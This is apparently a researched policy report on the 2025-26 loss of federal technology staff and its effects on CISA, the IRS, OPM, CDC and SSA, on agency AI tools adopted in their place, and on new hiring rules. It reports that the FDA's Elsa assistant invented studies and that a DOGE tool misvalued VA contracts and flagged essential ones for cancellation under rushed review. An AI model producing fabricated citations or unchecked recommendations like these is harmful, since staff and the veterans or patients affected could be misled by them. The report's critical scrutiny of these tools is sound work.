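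Lawmakers saw a contradiction between these plans and the administration's 2027 budget request, which would eliminate 867 positions. But many of CISA's positions are vacant, and the request would fund 2,865 positions, well above the agency's current staff of 2,200. It would also fund 2,528 full-time equivalents, according to the professional association AFCEA. Adding about 330 people would bring staffing almost exactly to that level. Adding 600, as Mullin plans, would exceed it by about 270, so his plan would require more money for salaries or further departures.

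The request would also cut services that CISA has only partly withdrawn. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would remove 71 field advisers, the election security program and about 60 percent of penetration tests for outside organizations, or some 240 tests a year. It would add 137 "critical" positions and 53 coordinators to work with states and territories. Overall, it would cut CISA's budget by about $386 million, to $2.49 billion. Congress had not completed its 2027 spending bills by mid-November 2026.

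On November 9 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that LoSapio promised senators a "gap analysis" of the cuts' effects but would not say that the agency needed a larger budget. The committee was not expected to vote before the end of November. If the Senate does not confirm LoSapio before it adjourns, Trump will have to nominate him again in 2027, and the 12-month rebuilding period that Mullin described will start even later.

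## Audits of federal systems after the departures

Outside cyber defense, auditors have examined how the staff cuts affected some federal services. Their clearest finding is that two Internal Revenue Service (IRS) systems for handling paper tax returns were not ready for the 2026 filing season.

### How auditors link a delay to missing staff

GAO audits agencies for Congress, and inspectors general audit them from within. Both compare what an agency did with what it should have done under a law, a written policy or its own plan, then look for the cause of any gap. IRS policy, for example, is to process an individual's paper return within 13 working days. GAO's *2026 Filing Season* (2026) reports an average of 30 days that season. GAO used six years of IRS data, checked how reliable they were and asked officials to explain the changes.

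Auditors can measure a delay more easily than they can explain it, because they cannot rerun a filing season with the missing staff. They rely on officials' explanations, documents that predate the problem, and timing. A warning written months before the problem is stronger evidence than an official's later explanation, because officials may rather blame a staff shortage than admit a management mistake.

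The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, counted departures in its *Snapshot Report* (2026) but did not try to explain them, independently validate the IRS's data, or make recommendations.

### Paper tax returns in 2026

The IRS had lost 1,480 technology staff, or 17 percent, by the end of September 2025, according to GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026). TIGTA counted 2,497 departures, or 29 percent, by January 2026. Much of the increase probably came from people whose paid leave ran until late 2025. TIGTA also gives a figure of 42 percent, which includes 1,143 people whom the IRS had moved to its chief operating officer's staff.

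Departures among the staff who handled technology purchases affected paper returns the most. IRS officials told GAO that losing experienced staff in this group had delayed the paperwork for buying programming updates. The systems that process paper returns needed those updates because of a July 2025 tax law and the administration's decision to phase out paper refund checks. Because of the delay, one system could not process individuals' new paper returns for the first six weeks of 2026, and the scanner for business returns could not process new ones all season.

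An internal IRS report from December 18, 2025, supports this explanation. It warned that critical systems would not be ready and that the loss of technology staff could harm the filing season. Managers also told TIGTA that unfinished programming had increased the backlog of paper returns, FedScoop reported. GAO's online summary says the IRS "didn't have staff to update some IT systems", but the full report attributes that explanation to officials and also mentions the extra work that the new law created.

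| Filing season measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Main reasons officials gave for the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to process an individual paper return | 20 | 16 | 30 | System not ready, fewer processing staff |
| Days to process a paper quarterly return from an employer | 25 | 45 | 72 | Scanner not ready, fewer processing staff |
| Days to issue a refund by paper check | 15 | 13 | 36 | Phase-out of paper checks |
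| Days to issue a refund by direct deposit | 14 | 13 | 13 | No change |
| Minutes waiting on the phone | 3 | 3 | 8 | Fewer staff on phones, lower service goal |
| Unanswered letters, in millions | 6.8 | 7.6 | 6.8 | Staff moved from phones to letters |

Employers' returns were already taking much longer in 2025, before most staff left, so the cuts cannot explain the whole increase since 2024. Paper refunds slowed mainly because of a policy choice.

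Most taxpayers would not have noticed the failure of the paper systems, because taxpayers filed 95 percent of returns electronically. The IRS processed about 98 percent of all returns by the end of the season, the same share as in 2025. FedScoop's *IT cuts led to delays in IRS's processing of paper returns* reports that Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told senators it was the "most successful filing season" in history. His claim is hard to reconcile with the paper delays and longer phone waits, but the main electronic service kept working.

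Contractors also limited the damage. The IRS sent 3.7 million business paper returns to outside scanning companies, up from 443,000, and the companies had scanned nearly all of them by the end of the season. IRS staff processed another 860,000, which was 80 percent fewer than in 2025, but the combined total of roughly 4.5 million was close to the previous year's. The fall in staff processing therefore mostly reflects work moving to contractors, and the 72-day average is a better measure of the harm.

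### Separating staff losses from other causes

The best evidence that departures slowed the IRS comes from 2025. The IRS required filing season staff who accepted deferred resignation to stay until at least May 15, because Treasury considered their work critical. TIGTA found that the cuts had "no significant impact" on that season, as quoted in Accounting Today's *TIGTA worried about tax season amid IRS staff cuts*. About 1,700 people then left the unit that processes returns, most of them at the end of June. By the end of September, a paper return took an average of 36 days to process, compared with 27 a year earlier. The autumn shutdown had not yet begun, so it cannot have caused the delay. Because these employees mostly processed returns, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of losing technologists.

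The shutdown also delayed hiring at the IRS and led it to furlough more than 70 percent of its processing staff. The agency's unprocessed individual paper returns rose from about 52,000 in December 2024 to 294,000 a year later, according to TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service's Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season* (2026). But about 4,100 of the 7,100 technology staff kept working, mainly on testing systems for the coming season, so the shutdown explains the backlog better than it explains why the two systems weren't ready.

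Staff losses explain less about the IRS's long-term modernization, because the agency's leaders chose to stop the work before they had lost most of the people doing it. In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). In April, Treasury began the resignation program that most departing IRS employees used. By June the IRS had drafted a plan to replace the 23 programs with nine initiatives, and its leaders may have had good reasons to start again.

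Some of these projects had been late for years. In 2009 the IRS began replacing the system that holds individuals' tax accounts. It had spent $2 billion on the project by September 2024 and did not expect to finish until 2028. The pause also interrupted work that was going fairly well, since the IRS reported that most of its modernization projects were on schedule in fiscal 2024.

The IRS lost funding as well as staff. Congress cut its regular budget by 9 percent for fiscal 2026 and had already taken back much of the extra money it gave the agency in 2022, though not the $4.8 billion for modernizing technology. A scanning contract ended in May 2025, and the IRS relied on a temporary one until September. Officials said this uncertainty made it hard to decide how many people they needed to process returns. In May 2026 TIGTA warned that staff losses and shrinking modernization funds would limit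 the agency's effort to eliminate paper, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Staff Losses Complicate Paperless Goal, Watchdog Warns*.

Treasury had told Congress that it would cut IRS staff only "in concert with modernization efforts", but GAO found that the cuts were "not targeted or strategic". Treasury refused no IRS employees who applied to the first deferred resignation program and only nine filing season employees in the second. In August 2025 the IRS identified 16 areas, including technology, where it might have lost critical expertise. It invited 1,262 people who had taken deferred resignation to return, and 422 had done so by January 2026.

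### The IRS's capacity to oversee its own AI

The IRS also lost three-quarters of its AI governance team, which checked the agency's use of AI, according to a GAO audit described by Government Executive (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the chief technology officer's AI team lost half its staff and suspended 10 of its 11 projects. The procurement office, which handles contracts for AI tools, lost 40 percent of its staff.

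GAO warned that the IRS might have to stop using some AI systems, or might deploy others without enough people to oversee them. It did not report actual errors, such as an AI system wrongly selecting someone for an audit. But the White House's April 2025 memo requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, and the IRS now has far fewer people to supervise that testing.

### Health benefits for postal workers

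OPM's health insurance program for postal workers, retirees and their families began coverage in January 2025. The program depends on a data platform that holds enrollment records for about 1.7 million people and exchanges them with insurers and other agencies. If the platform failed, OPM could not reliably check eligibility, and members could not enroll online.

*The U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Postal Service Health Benefits Program* (2025), a report by OPM's inspector general, describes staff losses on the team that runs the program's platform. OPM's managers thought they needed at least 11 skilled people to run the platform and do their other work, but they had seven. The January hiring freeze stopped recruitment for the four vacancies, and OPM withdrew a job offer that one candidate had already accepted. Four of the seven staff took deferred resignation, which OPM had designed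 for the whole government. OPM lent the team two specialists from another office, but both of them also took deferred resignation.

The program also had a funding gap. Congress had provided an extra $24 million to set it up but left that money out of the spending law it passed in March 2025. OPM replied that it had reassigned staff, cut contract costs and moved savings to the program. The inspector general said OPM had not provided evidence that these steps solved the problem.

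The inspector general warned that the platform could fail but did not report a failure. All three of the report's recommendations were still open in June 2026, according to OPM OIG, meaning OPM had not yet satisfied its auditors. The staffing findings are unusually specific, tracing nearly every vacancy to the freeze or the resignation offer.

### The disease-tracking system

The evidence is weaker for the National Electronic Disease Surveillance System Base System, which more than 20 state and local health departments use to track diseases such as tuberculosis and hepatitis. No public audit appears to have examined how staff losses affected it. The main account comes from Itir Cole, a former USDS employee who led USDS's work with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

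Cole said the team had shrunk from about 20 people to a handful, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Shrinking tech team endangers a nationwide disease tracking system at CDC* (2025). The team had finished a modern version of the software and was about to test it with health departments. Cole thought the project had probably stalled. The CDC said it was still preparing to introduce the system in a few states, with help from DOGE staff, but did not say how many people remained on the team.

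The old system had serious problems long before the cuts. During the pandemic, Texas built up a backlog of about 350,000 test results because the state had not kept its version up to date and it could not process them fast enough. GAO's July 2026 report on disease surveillance relied on 18 experts who met in the spring of 2025. They pointed to outdated technology and a lack of common data standards, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*. GAO did not test whether recent departures had made either problem worse.

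Outside researchers found that the CDC was not updating nearly half of the databases they examined, according to The Independent's *Nearly half of CDC databases aren't being updated*. A health department spokesperson attributed such changes to "routine data quality and system management decisions". For some HIV data, however, the CDC had said on its own website that staff reductions were to blame, according to Giving Compass. Estimates of new HIV infections were still out of date in July 2026.

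### Social Security's phones and website

The Social Security Administration's inspector general audited the agency's phone service in December 2025. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, the agency announced that the audit had confirmed its published figures and "significant improvement" in service. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) emphasized that callers waited longer than the agency's main measure showed. Both can be right, because an agency can calculate an average correctly and still leave out part of the time callers wait.

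There is less evidence about the website. In a January 2026 list of the Social Security Administration's main challenges, the inspector general said the agency needed to improve its online, phone and office services and address staff losses (SSA OIG (2026)). NCPSSM, a group that campaigns to protect Social Security, says the website crashed five times in one month and blames the departure of experienced technology staff. No public audit seems to have tested that claim.

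### "Major system disruptions"

In January 2026 Nextgov/FCW asked Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, whether letting so many technologists leave had been a mistake. "It remains to be seen," he replied. "We haven't seen major system disruptions across the board."

Taken literally, that statement has held up. The audits published since then do not describe major systems failing across many agencies. But a failure at one agency can delay millions of tax returns without being a disruption "across the board". In the same month as the statement, the IRS could not process individuals' new paper returns, and its managers had known since December that critical systems would not be ready.

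The IRS failure also suggests why the effects of the departures may take time to appear. A small team can often keep an existing system running for months, especially if the work doesn't change. The IRS's paper systems failed when a new tax law and a new refund policy required updates. Other agencies may not discover what they have lost until they must make similar updates.

Auditors can measure a late project against its schedule, but they are less able to measure work that an agency never starts. Once the IRS had paused its 23 programs, it had no current schedule for them. If the agency drops a tool that would have reached taxpayers in 2027, an audit will not show it as delayed. In April 2025 the IRS also stopped sending Congress quarterly progress reports on modernization, though officials later said they were working to resume them.

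The gradual loss of knowledge is also hard to measure. At the IRS unit that detects identity theft and checks refundable tax credits, junior staff took over the duties of senior colleagues who had resigned. An auditor can record the staffing change, but a fraudulent refund that an experienced employee would have caught may look like any other refund.

The evidence also depends on which systems auditors review. GAO reviews the tax filing season every year, which is one reason the IRS's problems are so well documented, while smaller systems may go years without an audit. TIGTA said in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) that it too had fewer staff, because of the same Treasury resignation offers and hiring freeze that had reduced the IRS workforce.

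## Trials and deployments: AI tools in place of staff

AI tools have saved federal employees time on some tasks, but no published evaluation appears to show that the tools replaced the people who left in 2025. According to a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "smarter IT" and "this AI boom" could let the IRS employ fewer revenue agents without collecting less tax.

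### The case for replacing staff

In early 2025 Thomas Shedd, who closed 18F soon afterward, told GSA staff that the agency's acting head was pursuing an "AI-first strategy". According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future*, Shedd wanted GSA to offer AI coding agents to every agency and thought software could do much of the government's work, particularly in finance.

In April 2025, Anthony Jancso, an early DOGE recruiter, messaged about 2,000 former employees of the software company Palantir to recruit for a project to deploy AI agents. He said he had found more than 300 highly standardized federal roles, and that automating them would free "at least 70k FTEs" (full-time equivalents) for more valuable work within a year, according to Haskins and Elliott's WIRED article *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents*. Some recipients replied with clown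 emojis. Jancso called the project separate from DOGE, and it was unclear who would employ his recruits, so his figure is weak evidence of government policy.

In May 2025 Bessent told a House panel that the IRS had spent about $450 million the year before on processing paper, with nearly 6,500 full-time staff, according to Reuters' *Bessent says $2 billion cut from IRS technology budget without disruptions* (2025). Reuters also reported that he aimed to bring the cost below $20 million by the end of Trump's term. Software could plausibly replace people in this work, because copying figures from paper forms is repetitive and a clerk can check the result against the original.

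A year later Bessent defended a proposed $1.4 billion cut to the IRS budget. Leddy, in *Bessent Defends Proposed $1.4B IRS Budget Cut*, reports that Bessent cited a 12 percent rise in enforcement recoveries, to nearly $41 billion, despite earlier cuts. He credited technology that prompts taxpayers to fix likely errors before an audit. Some of that money may have come from audits that began before the staff left, so one year's results are not enough to show whether technology can replace them. Senator Jon Husted, a Republican, supported Bessent, saying technology had helped to "reduce head count and improve outcomes" when he worked in Ohio's government.

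### GSA's chatbot

The General Services Administration (GSA) gave its own chatbot, GSAi, to about 1,500 employees in March 2025. It could draft emails, summarize text and write code. GSA told staff not to enter nonpublic information. One employee told WIRED that month that the chatbot was about as good as an intern.

In August 2025 GSA opened a successor, USAi, to other agencies so they could try models from several companies. In GovCIO Media's *GSA Positions Itself as a Federal AI ‘Enabler,’ CAIO Says*, GSA's AI chief, Whitman, described "a huge appetite" for that kind of choice. Demand for a tool does not show how much more work people finish with it.

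### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

DOGE used another early tool for a much harder task, finding contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no government or health care experience, wrote the program in March 2025 and finished the first version on his second day at work. ProPublica obtained the code and showed it to outside experts. The program sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to an older OpenAI model, with instructions to label the contract "munchable" unless it directly supported patient care.

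The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in public databases. ProPublica found that the program also flagged contracts for internet service and for a core part of VA's purchasing system.

A newer model would probably have read the dollar values correctly, but it would still have lacked the information to judge whether a hospital could manage without a contract. A contract's opening pages rarely explain that, and Lavingia's instructions did not describe how VA works or which contracts the law requires.

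Lavingia admitted that the code made mistakes but said that VA staff corrected the values and that nobody canceled a contract "without human review". VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But one employee recalled having only a few hours to defend a contract earlier that year, before Lavingia joined, and an email that predated his analysis limited staff to 255 characters. If the people who reviewed his list worked under similar conditions, they could not have corrected many errors.

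By June 2025 VA had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencer for cancer research. It may have canceled some for reasons other than the flag. VA put its total cancellations at nearly 600, while Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee later counted 655 and complained that VA's lists were incomplete, ProPublica reported.

### The tool for repealing regulations

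DOGE also built a tool to find regulations that agencies could repeal. DOGE estimated in its presentation that agencies could delete 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal rules, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*.

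The version at HUD was called SweetREX, after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. It compared each section of the regulations with the law it was based on and recommended keeping, deleting or trimming the section. Policy staff and lawyers marked where they disagreed, and the tool then drafted the legal documents for the repeal.

Employees made the final decisions, but DOGE told them to treat deletion as "the default case". In the reviewer guide, published in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), DOGE asked them for three or four sentences to keep a section the tool had marked for deletion, but only one to delete a section the tool had recommended keeping. The guide also listed criteria beyond legal research, such as whether a rule's costs appear to outweigh its public benefits.

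DOGE estimated that the tool would cut a legal team's work on each section from 30 hours to 1.2. These figures were at least largely forecasts, because about two-thirds of the saving would come from analyzing public comments and drafting final rules, functions that DOGE had scheduled for August and September 2025. A former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions about comment reviews "wildly incorrect" because they often take weeks, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*.

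One HUD employee said the AI had wrongly flagged some rules as going beyond the law, The Daily Beast reported. HUD replied that it did not intend the tool to replace its staff's judgment. It is unclear whether HUD has repealed any rule based on the tool's output. The department's public AI inventory does not list the tool.

### The FDA's assistant

The FDA launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, after layoffs in April. Elsa summarizes reports of side effects, compares drug labels and helps staff review plans for clinical trials. The president's budget proposed cutting another 1,940 FDA posts, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*.

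Some employees told CNN that Elsa invented studies. One said that "anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable" (The Decoder, *FDA is using an AI system*). The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and said other language models shared it. But three of the six current and former employees CNN interviewed had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes (Gizmodo, *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*). Staff interviewed for *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) were also divided. One reviewer had checked Elsa's answers and found them correct.

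By December 2025, more than 70 percent of staff used Elsa voluntarily, according to the FDA. That suggests many of them found it useful, but does not show how often Elsa was wrong.

Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that the FDA has replaced Anthropic's Claude with Google's Gemini as the model underlying Elsa, its AI assistant. With Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, the agency also began connecting the assistant to a platform that combines more than 40 data sources, so that staff would not have to upload documents by hand. Because of these changes, reports of invented studies in 2025 are poor evidence of Elsa's current accuracy.

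The FDA says human experts verify everything that goes into and comes out of Elsa. Athni warns that sudden staff cuts could leave too few people to do this checking, and that reviewers who rely on summaries may gradually lose the skill of judging the original evidence.

### Agents and voicebots at the IRS

The IRS began using AI agents from the software company Salesforce in November 2025, after losing about a quarter of its workforce. The agents summarize and search cases for its lawyers, its appeals office and the staff who help taxpayers with unresolved problems. A Salesforce executive told Axios that the agents are not allowed to make final decisions or pay out money (Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025)). An IRS lawyer in the same report thought the layoffs probably had causes other than AI.

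Automated systems answered 41 percent of phone calls to the IRS in the 2026 filing season, up from 34 percent, according to GAO (2026). But voicebots completed only 17 percent of the calls they took, and most of the other callers hung up or transferred to a person, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Review of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026). The share of calls answered by automated systems therefore greatly overstates how many callers they helped. Employees answered 20 percent fewer calls.

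TIGTA (2026) found that the IRS also expanded the chat tools it uses in debt collection without measuring how well they worked. FedScoop reported that IRS records showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system's limit was three. The IRS cannot tell from data like these how many employees the tools could replace.

The IRS has made progress in automating the processing of paper forms, scanning over 750,000 more individual paper returns in the 2026 season than in 2025. But the work still needed people, and *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* reports that an interim scanning contractor had trouble hiring them. Bessent told senators in April 2026 that paper costs had fallen from $45 million to $20 million, Leddy reports. A year earlier, Bessent had given a starting figure ten times as high, so the saving cannot be judged from his testimony.

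AI can also depend on the employees it is supposed to replace. An IRS official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because the IRS might not have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits would also leave the agency with less data for training later models.

### From minutes saved to posts

British trials provide better measurements than any of these deployments. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, to 20,000 civil servants for three months. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

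The Department for Business and Trade tested the same assistant with 1,000 licenses and watched some employees do set tasks with and without it. Its 2025 evaluation found that users summarized reports and wrote emails faster and better, though the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides faster but worse, and analyzed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The department found no solid evidence that saving time had made staff more productive, but it had collected little data on this.

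The figure of 26 minutes is easy to turn into posts. In an agency of 10,000 people who work eight hours a day, it comes to about 4,333 hours a day, or 542 full-time jobs. Before the agency could cut 542 posts, several other things would have to be true:

- Everyone would have to save as much time as the people in the trial. If only half the staff used the tool, the total would fall to 271 posts.
- The estimates would have to include time spent correcting the tool's mistakes. If users forgot to count ten minutes of checking a day, the total for the whole staff would be 333.
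- The agency would have to be able to combine the saved time. Six specialists would save 156 minutes a day between them, about a third of a job, but if each covered a different subject it could not spare any of them.
- The amount of work would have to stay the same. Staff who draft letters faster may simply send more of them.

Even if all of this were true, the saving would be 5.4 percent of the workforce. If an agency loses a quarter of its staff, as the IRS did, each remaining employee has to save 120 minutes a day, doing what used to be eight hours of work in six, to get the same work done.

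### What the tools of 2026 change

In 2024, Copilot mainly helped with one document or message at a time, but current agents can complete whole tasks. The time they save depends on how often they succeed and how long people take to check the results.

Suppose an agency gives such agents 100 tasks that would each take an employee three hours, and the agents complete half of them. That would save 150 hours, but if each result took 45 minutes to check, the net saving would be 75 hours, a quarter of the original work. If the agents completed only 20 of the tasks, the agency would lose 15 hours. This assumes that failed attempts are worthless, which is a little harsh, but it shows how a better success rate can turn a net loss of time into a saving. Evidence from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how many posts AI could replace in 2027.

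The success rate would probably vary by type of work, just as Copilot did better with summaries than with spreadsheets. An agency would therefore have to measure the rate on its own tasks before deciding which posts it could cut.

### Decisions and checks that need people

The work that is easiest to hand over to AI tools has results that are easy to check. For example, the IRS is developing tools to translate its 60-year-old computer code into a modern language, and says it will need fewer people who know the old one as a result. Programmers can run both versions on the same tax returns and compare the results.

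An official who cancels a contract, repeals a rule or approves a drug has to give reasons and answer for the decision to courts or Congress, and that would be true even if a model made fewer mistakes. Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA* argues that the way the government buys tools like SweetREX is undermining agencies' duty to make reasoned decisions. An official's signature adds little if the official has no time to read the evidence, or if rejecting the tool's advice takes more work than accepting it.

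Some checks do not require AI specialists. A contracting officer could have noticed the false $34 million values, and a housing lawyer could spot a misread statute. Measuring how often a tool is wrong is harder, because someone has to choose a fair sample of cases, work out the right answers and repeat the test when the model changes, as Elsa's did. Outside contractors could run such tests. GSA could share the results between agencies, but a model that summarizes contracts well may still misread a clinical trial.

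In February 2026 the IRS brought back a review of high-impact AI by data scientists, lawyers and tax professionals. The agency may struggle to find enough data scientists for it. GAO found that the IRS had requested a few computer scientists, computer engineers and a data scientist in its hiring plan, but had not identified any of those jobs as supporting AI.

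## Hiring rules and hiring results after the cuts

Agencies need permission to hire data scientists to review their AI, and from January 2025 that permission was hard to get. Later that year the administration set out to recruit 1,000 technologists through a program called Tech Force. By mid-November 2026, about 500 were at work.

### From a freeze to standing controls

On January 20, 2025, Trump barred federal agencies from creating civilian jobs or filling any that were vacant at noon that day. The exemptions covered immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, according to the Congressional Research Service. A job defending federal networks might qualify under national security, but a data science job detecting tax fraud probably would not. Trump extended the freeze twice, the second time until October 15.

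His February order added a limit of one hire for every four departures. Vought and Kupor (2025), in *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, told agencies to count only departures in the fiscal year that had begun on October 1. That made the limit much tighter, because so many people had left on September 30. An agency that lost 400 people that day and 40 more over the next two months could hire 10 people, instead of the 110 it could have hired if all 440 departures had counted. OPM could grant exceptions or let an agency count canceled contractor positions as departures.

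When the freeze expired, Trump signed Executive Order 14356, *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (White House, 2025). It kept the general ban on filling vacancies but let agencies hire through a new process. A committee of senior officials in each agency must approve every vacancy, and each agency must write an annual staffing plan with OPM and the White House budget office. Once an agency submits its plan, the plan replaces the four-to-one limit. Vought and Kupor wanted each committee to have five to nine members, most of them political appointees, including the chair.

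Under the order, the head of a cabinet department can bypass the process and personally approve any hire. The White House's own offices, including USDS, are exempt.

Trump's stated aim was to protect the reductions while staffing "critical mission needs". He wrote in the order that agencies had already exceeded four departures for each hire. That figure probably excludes exempt jobs, since agencies hired about 34 people for every 100 who left in 2025 across all jobs. Government Executive (2025) described the order as an indefinite extension of the freeze. It reported that experts wanted agencies to fill skills gaps left by the cuts but warned that tying staffing plans to "administration priorities" could politicize the hiring of career staff.

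### One vacancy, step by step

If a data scientist who works on hurricane forecasts leaves NOAA, the merit hiring plan of May 2025 governs much of how the office hires a replacement. The plan, written by OPM and the White House Domestic Policy Council, told agencies to hire in under 80 days, compared with an average of 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to MeriTalk. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's account of the hiring process and adds the committee from order 14356. The time for a security clearance comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

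| Step | What happens | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The hiring committee approves the vacancy | Adds a wait, though agencies can submit vacancies in batches |
| Job analysis | The office defines the duties and the skills they require | Saves time if an earlier analysis still fits |
| Announcement | Personnel staff post the job with four essay questions | Adds work for applicants |
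| Screening | Personnel staff check eligibility, and applicants take at least one skills test | Takes time to set up, but saves managers from interviewing weak candidates |
| Ranking | The agency sets a passing score and sends the manager a list | Little change |
| Selection | The manager interviews candidates, with agency leaders involved in the choice | Adds a wait if leaders are busy |
| Clearance | Investigators check the recruit's background, if the job requires it | Two to six months, or more |

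NOAA could skip several of these steps if another agency had recently tested data scientists. Under the plan, agencies are to share their lists of qualified candidates, so the manager could go almost straight to interviews. This could save weeks, especially for an office that hires a data scientist only once every few years and has no test of its own.

The committee's reviews could use up some of the time saved. Vought and Kupor told its members to use their own judgment and not "routinely defer" to the people requesting a position. A deputy secretary may not know why a forecasting office needs a data scientist, so someone has to explain it. Agencies can set up subcommittees closer to the work, which would help.

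A security clearance can take six months, which is longer than the rest of the hiring process combined and more than twice the 80-day hiring target. The merit plan's tests and shared lists do not shorten it. Agencies can let recruits start on an interim clearance, but the Institute for Law & AI found that they use this option unevenly.

### Skills tests

The strongest part of the merit plan for technical hiring is its ban on ranking applicants by how they rate themselves. A two-hour exercise with messy weather data would separate an applicant who has built forecasting systems for years from one who has never trained a model.

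This change has support beyond the Trump administration. In the Chance to Compete Act of December 2024, Congress had already told OPM to replace self-ratings with technical tests. The new ranking system, known as the "rule of many", comes from a defense law for fiscal 2019. The merit plan put both the tests and the ranking system into practice, and OPM offers ready-made tests for 135 types of federal job.

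Agencies still need people who know the work to write and grade the tests. A general test of reasoning may not show whether someone can tell a real improvement in a forecast from a lucky one. An agency that has lost most of its data scientists may have nobody left to write a better exercise or grade the answers, although it can pay outside experts. OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Resources* lists new guidance, dated February 2026, on self-ratings. That was nine months after the ban, so some agencies may have been slow to change.

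### The essay question about the president's priorities

The plan's essay questions were much more controversial. Agencies had to show four of them to applicants for most professional and administrative jobs. Three were about the Constitution, government efficiency and the applicant's work ethic. The other asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" and told them to name one or two that were significant to them.

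Critics called this a loyalty test. Ascher and Harris (2025) argued in *Trump’s ‘Merit Hiring Plan’ Has a First Amendment Problem* that it was unlawful. Within a month of the plan's release, OPM told agencies not to use the essays to decide whether someone was qualified. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* (2025) called this a rare reversal. OPM guidance also let agencies drop the questions for particular jobs.

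Three unions sued in November 2025. In their complaint, published by Democracy Forward (2025), they argued that the administration wanted to fill nearly every level of the civil service with loyalists, and that political appointees would read the answers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the unions brought their claims under the First Amendment, the Privacy Act and the law that requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions.

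Scott Kupor, OPM's director, replied that the essays were "strictly optional" and that the plan banned ideological tests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*. But the unions told the court on April 27, 2026, that some applicants could not skip the question, FedManager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays* reported. OPM sent agencies new guidance the next day. It clarified in a follow-up message that agencies had to ask the questions but could not mark the answers as required or reject anyone for leaving them blank.

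On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked the question about the president's priorities while the case continues. He found that the unions would probably win their First Amendment claim and that applicants would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, according to AFSCME (2026), one of the unions. Wagner (2026) reports that the judge did not think he could stop agencies from considering answers they already had (*Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*). By the time of the ruling, the question had appeared in more than 70,000 job postings (Santizo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants*).

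The number of postings shows how widely agencies asked the question, but not how many people decided not to apply or whether anyone lost a job because of an answer. Federal workers who gave statements in the case said the question discouraged them from speaking freely, which is different from a documented rejection.

A NOAA data scientist's favorite executive order doesn't show whether they can improve a forecast or whether they will carry out lawful policies they dislike, though there is a reasonable argument for asking civil servants about the second. The essays are also weak evidence of ability, since an applicant can get a language model to write all four in a minute. A strong candidate with a private-sector offer may skip the application. Two weeks after the ruling, OPM introduced a replacement that focuses more on following instructions and less on personal politics (Wagner, 2026, *Following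 court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*).

### Tech Force

OPM launched Tech Force on December 15, 2025, to bring software engineers, data specialists and other technologists into agencies, mostly for two-year terms. In its announcement, OPM linked the program to Trump's AI Action Plan and said the government needed technical talent to modernize. It planned to hire about 1,000 people a year. Kupor said the first 1,000 could be in place as early as the end of March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

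They were not. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) has the latest count.

| Date | Measure | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Expressed interest | over 35,000 | America First Policy Institute |
| Early February 2026 | Applied | 6,000 | Nextgov/FCW |
| Late May 2026 | Hired, including people who had not started | 180 to 200 | Nextgov/FCW |
| Late May 2026 | At work | about 10 | FedScoop |
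| June 2026 | At work | about 60 | FedScoop |
| November 17, 2026 | At work | about 500 | FedScoop |

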